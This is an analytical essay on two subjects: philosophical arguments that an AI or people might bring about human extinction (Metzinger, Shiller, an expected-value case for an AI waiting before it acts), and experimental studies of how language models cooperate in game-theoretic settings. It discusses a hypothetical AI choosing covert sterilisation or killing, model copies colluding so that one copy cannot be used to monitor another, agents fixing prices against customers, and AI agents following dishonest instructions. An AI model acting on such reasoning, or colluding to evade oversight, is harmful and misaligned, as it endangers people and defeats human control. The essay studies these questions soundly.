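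Gloor also doubts that anyone could build an AI to "do ethics" without first deciding much of the answer. An AI that infers people's values from their choices will never classify their wish to survive as a bias. If it instead tries to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it must choose among many ways of making them consistent. Metzinger's result can arise only if the designers allow the AI to reach a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects.

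They would therefore have to decide beforehand whether humans may veto the result. A veto might preserve a moral blind spot like those of earlier generations, but without one, people might end up with "progress" that had nothing to do with their values. Gloor favours a compromise that gives people with different values most of what they want. This would probably rule out universal anti-natalism but could include using technology to remove suffering from human lives.

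### Shiller's better-off successors

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reaches a similar conclusion about humans for almost the opposite reason. He wants future beings to have the best possible lives, whereas Metzinger's AI aims to reduce the number of beings who suffer. Shiller addresses his argument to people, not to an AI.

Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of human minds, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty. He also assumes that their makers could fairly easily leave out ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

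He adds a moral principle to these. Most people think it wrong to greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice affects who will be born. For example, heavy pollution would be wrong even though the people it harmed might never have been born under a different policy. Shiller argues that if we must avoid making the future much worse in such cases, we should also make it much better when that requires a comparatively small sacrifice from us.

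Land, energy and materials are limited. If the same resources could support either a billion people with a wellbeing of 50 each or two billion artificial beings with a wellbeing of 90 each, the second choice would produce 180 billion units of wellbeing instead of 50 billion. Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, humans should arrange their own extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have artificial descendants for company. He calls this the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty.

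One objection to Shiller's argument is that struggle and imperfection give human life its depth. Shiller answers that artificial beings could have obstacles and limits too. A stronger objection is that he treats human lives as replaceable by better ones. A parent wouldn't accept a happier child in place of their own, and someone might likewise value humanity itself, beyond the wellbeing it contains. Shiller grants that people are attached to their species but finds no weighty justification for this attachment. Whether his argument succeeds depends largely on whether the attachment needs a justification.

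Creating artificial minds doesn't require humans to disappear, either. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that they could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. If these minds can live in space, leaving Earth to humans would take very little from them. Replacing humans would still produce slightly more wellbeing, but someone who gives any weight to humanity's continuation could reasonably forgo that gain.

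### Consent and the chance of being wrong

Voluntary extinction requires almost everyone to take part. If only 1 per cent of eight billion people kept having children, and their numbers doubled every 50 years, they would number eight billion after about 330 years. Shiller's ban on force would therefore probably keep humanity in existence.

Metzinger notes that anti-natalists generally don't want to kill anyone, and he expects humans to go to war with his AI. But the premises about suffering don't by themselves limit the AI to persuasion. Secret sterilisation or a painless death for everyone would also prevent future suffering. A peaceful outcome requires the AI to also value people's rights or consent enough to let some suffering continue.

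An AI that was unsure of its moral conclusions would have another reason to hold back. *Epistle to the successor*, an essay addressed to a future AI, suggests that preserving humanity leaves time to discover new reasons for keeping it. Let *p* be the probability that extinction would be better, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. By acting now, the AI can expect *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. If waiting would reveal the answer at a cost of *c*, it can expect *pG* − *c*. It should therefore wait when

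*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose the AI is 90 per cent sure that human extinction would be better, and a mistake would lose 100 units of value (*L*). Waiting is then worthwhile if it loses less than 10 units. The AI could reduce *L* by storing what it needed to recreate humans, though that wouldn't bring back the particular people or cultures it had destroyed.

The values in dispute also affect *c*. For Metzinger's AI, the harm of waiting includes the suffering of everyone born in the meantime, so it might not wait long. If an AI is certain of its values, *p* is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so any positive *c* is a reason to act at once.

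## Language models in cooperation games

Researchers can have current language models play games in which each player gains by being selfish but the group gains by cooperating. The results show whether more capable models, or models that reason for longer, cooperate more, although nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would keep a bargain with humans.

Many of these experiments use the public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Four players each start with 10 points and choose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including any who gave nothing. Each point a player gives therefore produces 2 points for the group but returns only 0.5 to the giver.

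If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player ends up with 20. If nobody gives, each player keeps 10. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the fourth ends up with 25 and the others with 15 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 5 points more by keeping its 10 points than by giving them. In a single round, a player that cares only about its own points therefore gives nothing.

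### Cooperation differs between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The games included public goods games and ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which the models knew the number of rounds and saw every earlier move. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

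How much a model cooperated was more closely associated with its developer than with its size, generation or reasoning ability. General ability doesn't explain the differences in cooperation, because the models scored about the same in games that require players to coordinate or to work out what others will guess.

Cooperation rates also changed between generations of the same developer's models, in different directions. Among OpenAI's Mini models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

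Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70 per cent of the time and its small Haiku models about 40 per cent, which Affonso takes as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. But the two groups had different opponents, which could explain some of the gap, because a model that returns cooperation will cooperate more when its opponents do. The larger models played only against fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. The Haiku models also played against other language models, many of which rarely cooperated.

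A fairer comparison is how often a model cooperates after each kind of move by its opponent.

| Model | After the opponent cooperates | After the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates, whatever its opponent does. Llama 3.3 cooperates more with opponents that have just defected, so an opponent could exploit it by defecting.

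The nine strongest models played each opponent only once in each game. The reported trial counts are also inconsistent, with 54,560 and about 3,300 trials in the two parts of the experiment but a stated total of 51,906. These problems probably don't explain differences as large as those in the table, but they might explain a gap of a few percentage points between two models.

### What happens in the last round

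As in Salib and Goldstein's model of repeated trades, cooperation can break down if selfish players know which round is the last. They expect defection in that round, when nobody can punish it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. In experiments, people don't fully follow it, and about 10 to 20 per cent still cooperate at the end.

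Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the last round. Some of its defections in that round were probably retaliation, because it rarely cooperates with an opponent that has just defected. GPT-5 Nano defected almost every time from the start.

If the opponent plays tit-for-tat and the game has the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects), a player that always defects scores 14 points over ten rounds, with 5 in the first and 1 in each of the others. One that always cooperates scores 30, and one that cooperates nine times and then defects scores 32. GPT-5 Nano's behaviour matches the strategy derived by backward induction, but it scores by far the least here. Backward induction is a good guide only if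 each player is confident that the other will follow it too.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro's record up to round nine is weak evidence of what it will do when nobody can punish it.

Earlier experiments on the same companies' models had different results. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did well in repeated games that reward self-interest, such as the prisoner's dilemma, but badly when they had to coordinate.

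*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports on evolutionary tournaments, in which players that score well make up a larger share of the next generation. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative, which was disastrous when most of the other players were hostile. The models' nearly 32,000 written explanations of their moves included reasoning about how long the game would last and what their opponent would probably do. A year later, Google's newest models were among the more cooperative in Affonso's experiment, and OpenAI's smallest were the least cooperative.

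### Does longer reasoning make models selfish?

In 2012 David Rand and colleagues found that people who decided quickly in a public goods game gave more than people who took their time. Other researchers dispute the team's explanation that people cooperate by intuition. Li and Shirado looked for the same pattern in AI in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025).

In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a one-round public goods game with four players, who could each give either all of their 100 points or none. It gave its points in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps it gave its points in only 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect.

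They then compared four pairs of models, each with one model that reasoned at length before answering and one that didn't. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated, with the non-reasoning model first.

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
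| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in all eight comparisons, but the size of the effect varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without long reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even when it used long reasoning.

Extended thinking had almost no effect on cooperation in the two newer pairs of models in Affonso's experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with extended thinking and 39.8 per cent without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time, and its thinking version 26.5 per cent. These models played repeated games, in which a selfish player can also gain by cooperating, so the results don't refute the earlier one. They do show that longer reasoning doesn't always reduce cooperation. Longer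 reasoning may mainly help a model find the choice that best serves what it takes to be the goal of the game.

Li and Shirado also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 players repeat the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling them the number of rounds. Groups with only GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups with only o1 players earned 740. These totals seem to count only what giving added to the players' starting points, since four players who gave 100 points in every round would add exactly 4,000.

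In groups with two players of each kind, o1 contributed slightly more as the game went on, but GPT-4o contributed less, and cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent to below 50 per cent. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in the same group because they benefited from contributions they hadn't matched. But the more o1 players a group had, the less it earned overall. o1's reasoning therefore helped it when its partners were generous, but a group made up only of o1 players would have earned much more by cooperating.

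### Punishments and rewards

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent had 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 before sharing it out. Agents also chose between two groups, each with its own pot. In one group, members could spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from its target.

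If all seven agents share a pot, each token given returns only 0.23 tokens to the giver, so an agent that gives all 20 ends up about 15.4 tokens worse off than if it had given none. One punishment from each of the other six agents would cost a free-rider 18 tokens, so giving would be the better choice. Once the agents expect this, they rarely need to punish anyone.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributions of 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Average payoff per round |
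|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The four models without extended reasoning gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models gave between 5.4 and 12.6. Contributions by o1-mini eventually fell to zero. But o3-mini gave more when the researchers set it to reason for longer, which doesn't fit the paper's title. This is weak evidence, because the high-effort version played only one 15-round game and its contributions varied widely.

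In that version, punishment more than wiped out the gains from cooperating. Contributions alone would have brought each agent about 47.5 tokens per round, but the agents ended up with 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The loss came from punishment because each punishment destroys 4 tokens, whereas rewards only move tokens between agents.

In the human experiment that this one copied, people gave 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded. Llama 3.3 gave about as much but almost never punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence at all. A group that relies on rewards might also do badly against a determined free-rider, who can go without rewards more easily than endure repeated punishment.

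Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment in Li and Shirado's experiment either. When another player took points from a third party, GPT-4o gave up points to punish the offender in 98 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than the non-reasoning versions in two of the three punishment games.

### Cooperation with similar players

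Two copies of a program can have reason to cooperate because they will make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason this way about players that merely resemble them. They gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma and a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was.

Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The defectors included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which both cooperated often in Affonso's ten-round games. The same model can therefore defect in a single round and cooperate in a longer game, as a purely selfish player might.

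As the score rose from 0 to 100 per cent, six models went from never cooperating to always cooperating, and they completed the change somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 per cent of trials at a score of 80 per cent, its highest rate, but never cooperated at 100 per cent. Each rate comes from only ten trials.

The right response to a score depends on what the score measures. If it is the chance that both players make the same choice, and they otherwise make opposite choices, the threshold for cooperating is again 71 per cent. Most of the models that calculated a threshold assumed instead that a player who didn't match them would defect. Cooperating then earns, on average, 3 points multiplied by the score, while defecting always earns 1 point, so cooperating is better when the score is above 33 per cent.

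In their written reasoning, the models mostly aimed to get the best result for themselves. They used arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality more often as the score rose, and they rarely considered the players' total welfare. The models therefore seem to cooperate with similar players out of self-interest rather than kindness.

The models were also easy to mislead. When Kundu and colleagues told them that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated more at higher scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the scores as noise, but at a score of 100 per cent DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. Anyone who could fake a similarity score could exploit such models.

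Real similarity scores produced mixed results. The team first based the scores on how often two models gave the same answers to a very hard exam. The models differed so much that they nearly always defected, averaging 1.02 points in a game where mutual defection gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation gives each 2. When the models instead rated their own similarity after reading each other's answers and explanations, they judged themselves much more alike and so averaged 1.62 points. In games with more than two players, similarity led to much less cooperation.

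### Newcomb-like questions

Newcomb-like questions test the reasoning behind such choices more directly. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, by Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), tested whether models understood the competing decision theories and which choice they preferred. Models that understood the theories better were more likely to prefer evidential to causal decision theory, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Evidential decision theory favours cooperating with a copy.

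Anthropic found the same pattern in its newer models. When the models used more computing power to reason longer about each answer in this test, they also agreed more with evidential decision theory, which recommends cooperating with a copy of oneself.

Functional decision theory may describe Mythos 5's choices better than evidential decision theory does. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that the functional and evidential answers were the same, and it always chose that answer. In the 12 where it concluded that they differed, it chose the functional answer 10 times. One of the 12 was a version of the termite letter in which a company hears from a perfect predictor about a possible scandal. Mythos 5 rejected the evidential reasoner's decision to pay.

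These are answers to puzzles, and Anthropic notes that the model may have been influenced by recognising that it was being tested. Training could also push models towards defection. Suppose developers train a model on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In a batch of 16 attempts, 12 cooperate and 4 defect, and each attempt plays all the others. Cooperating attempts average 2.2 points per game and defecting ones 4.2, so training strengthens defection, even though each copy would earn only 1 point per game if they all defected.

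Anthropic sees both risks and benefits in models that favour evidential reasoning. Copies of such a model might cooperate without contact, which would make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. But other agents might find it easier to cooperate with such models.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that could read an opponent's code before choosing a move. The best models scored above 85 per cent on a test of reasoning about such code. A population of models that started with cooperative, deceptive or purely selfish instructions settled close to a program equilibrium, where no player gains much by changing its program. This doesn't show that the models cooperated, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

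### What the choices are evidence of

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, usually with an explanation of why a rational player defects. A model that defects may therefore be giving the textbook answer rather than showing what it would do in a real conflict. Li and Shirado's prompts didn't instruct the models to earn as many points as possible, so each model had to infer the game's purpose. GPT-4o might have treated it as a question about good behaviour and o1 as an economics exercise. If so, more reasoning would make a model better at recognising the exercise without making it more selfish.

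Small changes to the prompt can also change the result. Some of Kundu and colleagues' models cooperated much less when the score measured how different the players were instead of how similar. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) found that some GPT-4o players cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. Other results are more stable. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules of their game and presented it as a story, Llama 3.3 still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly defected.

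The points in these games also have no value outside the game. Imaginary rewards didn't make models write better essays in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, so imaginary points may not influence how they play either. If so, a model might give its points away because it loses nothing by doing so, but act differently with a real budget. It might also defect in a game but handle a real customer's money scrupulously.

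### Human partners

It is hard to infer from these experiments how a model would treat people. Affonso's models played against each other and against fixed programs, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used only AI agents. In Li and Shirado's one-round games, the partner was imaginary, and the prompt called it "another participant", which a model could take to mean a person or another AI.

The similarity results give some reason to expect language models to cooperate less with humans than with other AI systems. Most of the models in that experiment cooperated only when they believed the other player decided as they did, and a model has little reason to believe this of a person. But developers train models to help the people they talk to, and a game with an anonymous participant may not show the effect of that training. Affonso also cites work by Crandall and colleagues, who found that machine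 players could sustain cooperation with humans if they could signal their intentions. Those players weren't language models, but the finding suggests that cooperation depends on communication as well as on the player's disposition.

When a company uses a model to negotiate, the company's instructions may matter more than the model's own tendencies. Köbis and colleagues found that AI agents complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to be dishonest, while human agents complied with 42 per cent. A model that cooperates reliably in a laboratory game might still cheat the other side if its user asked it to.

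Cooperation between AI systems can also harm people. Suppose two shops use AI agents to set the price of the same kettle. Each shop makes more if both charge £30 than if both charge £20, but either could win most of the customers by undercutting the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the shops, and cooperation means keeping the price at £30, so customers pay more. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude in this way against users or outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also cooperated with each other, and they harmed a company that had no part in their test.
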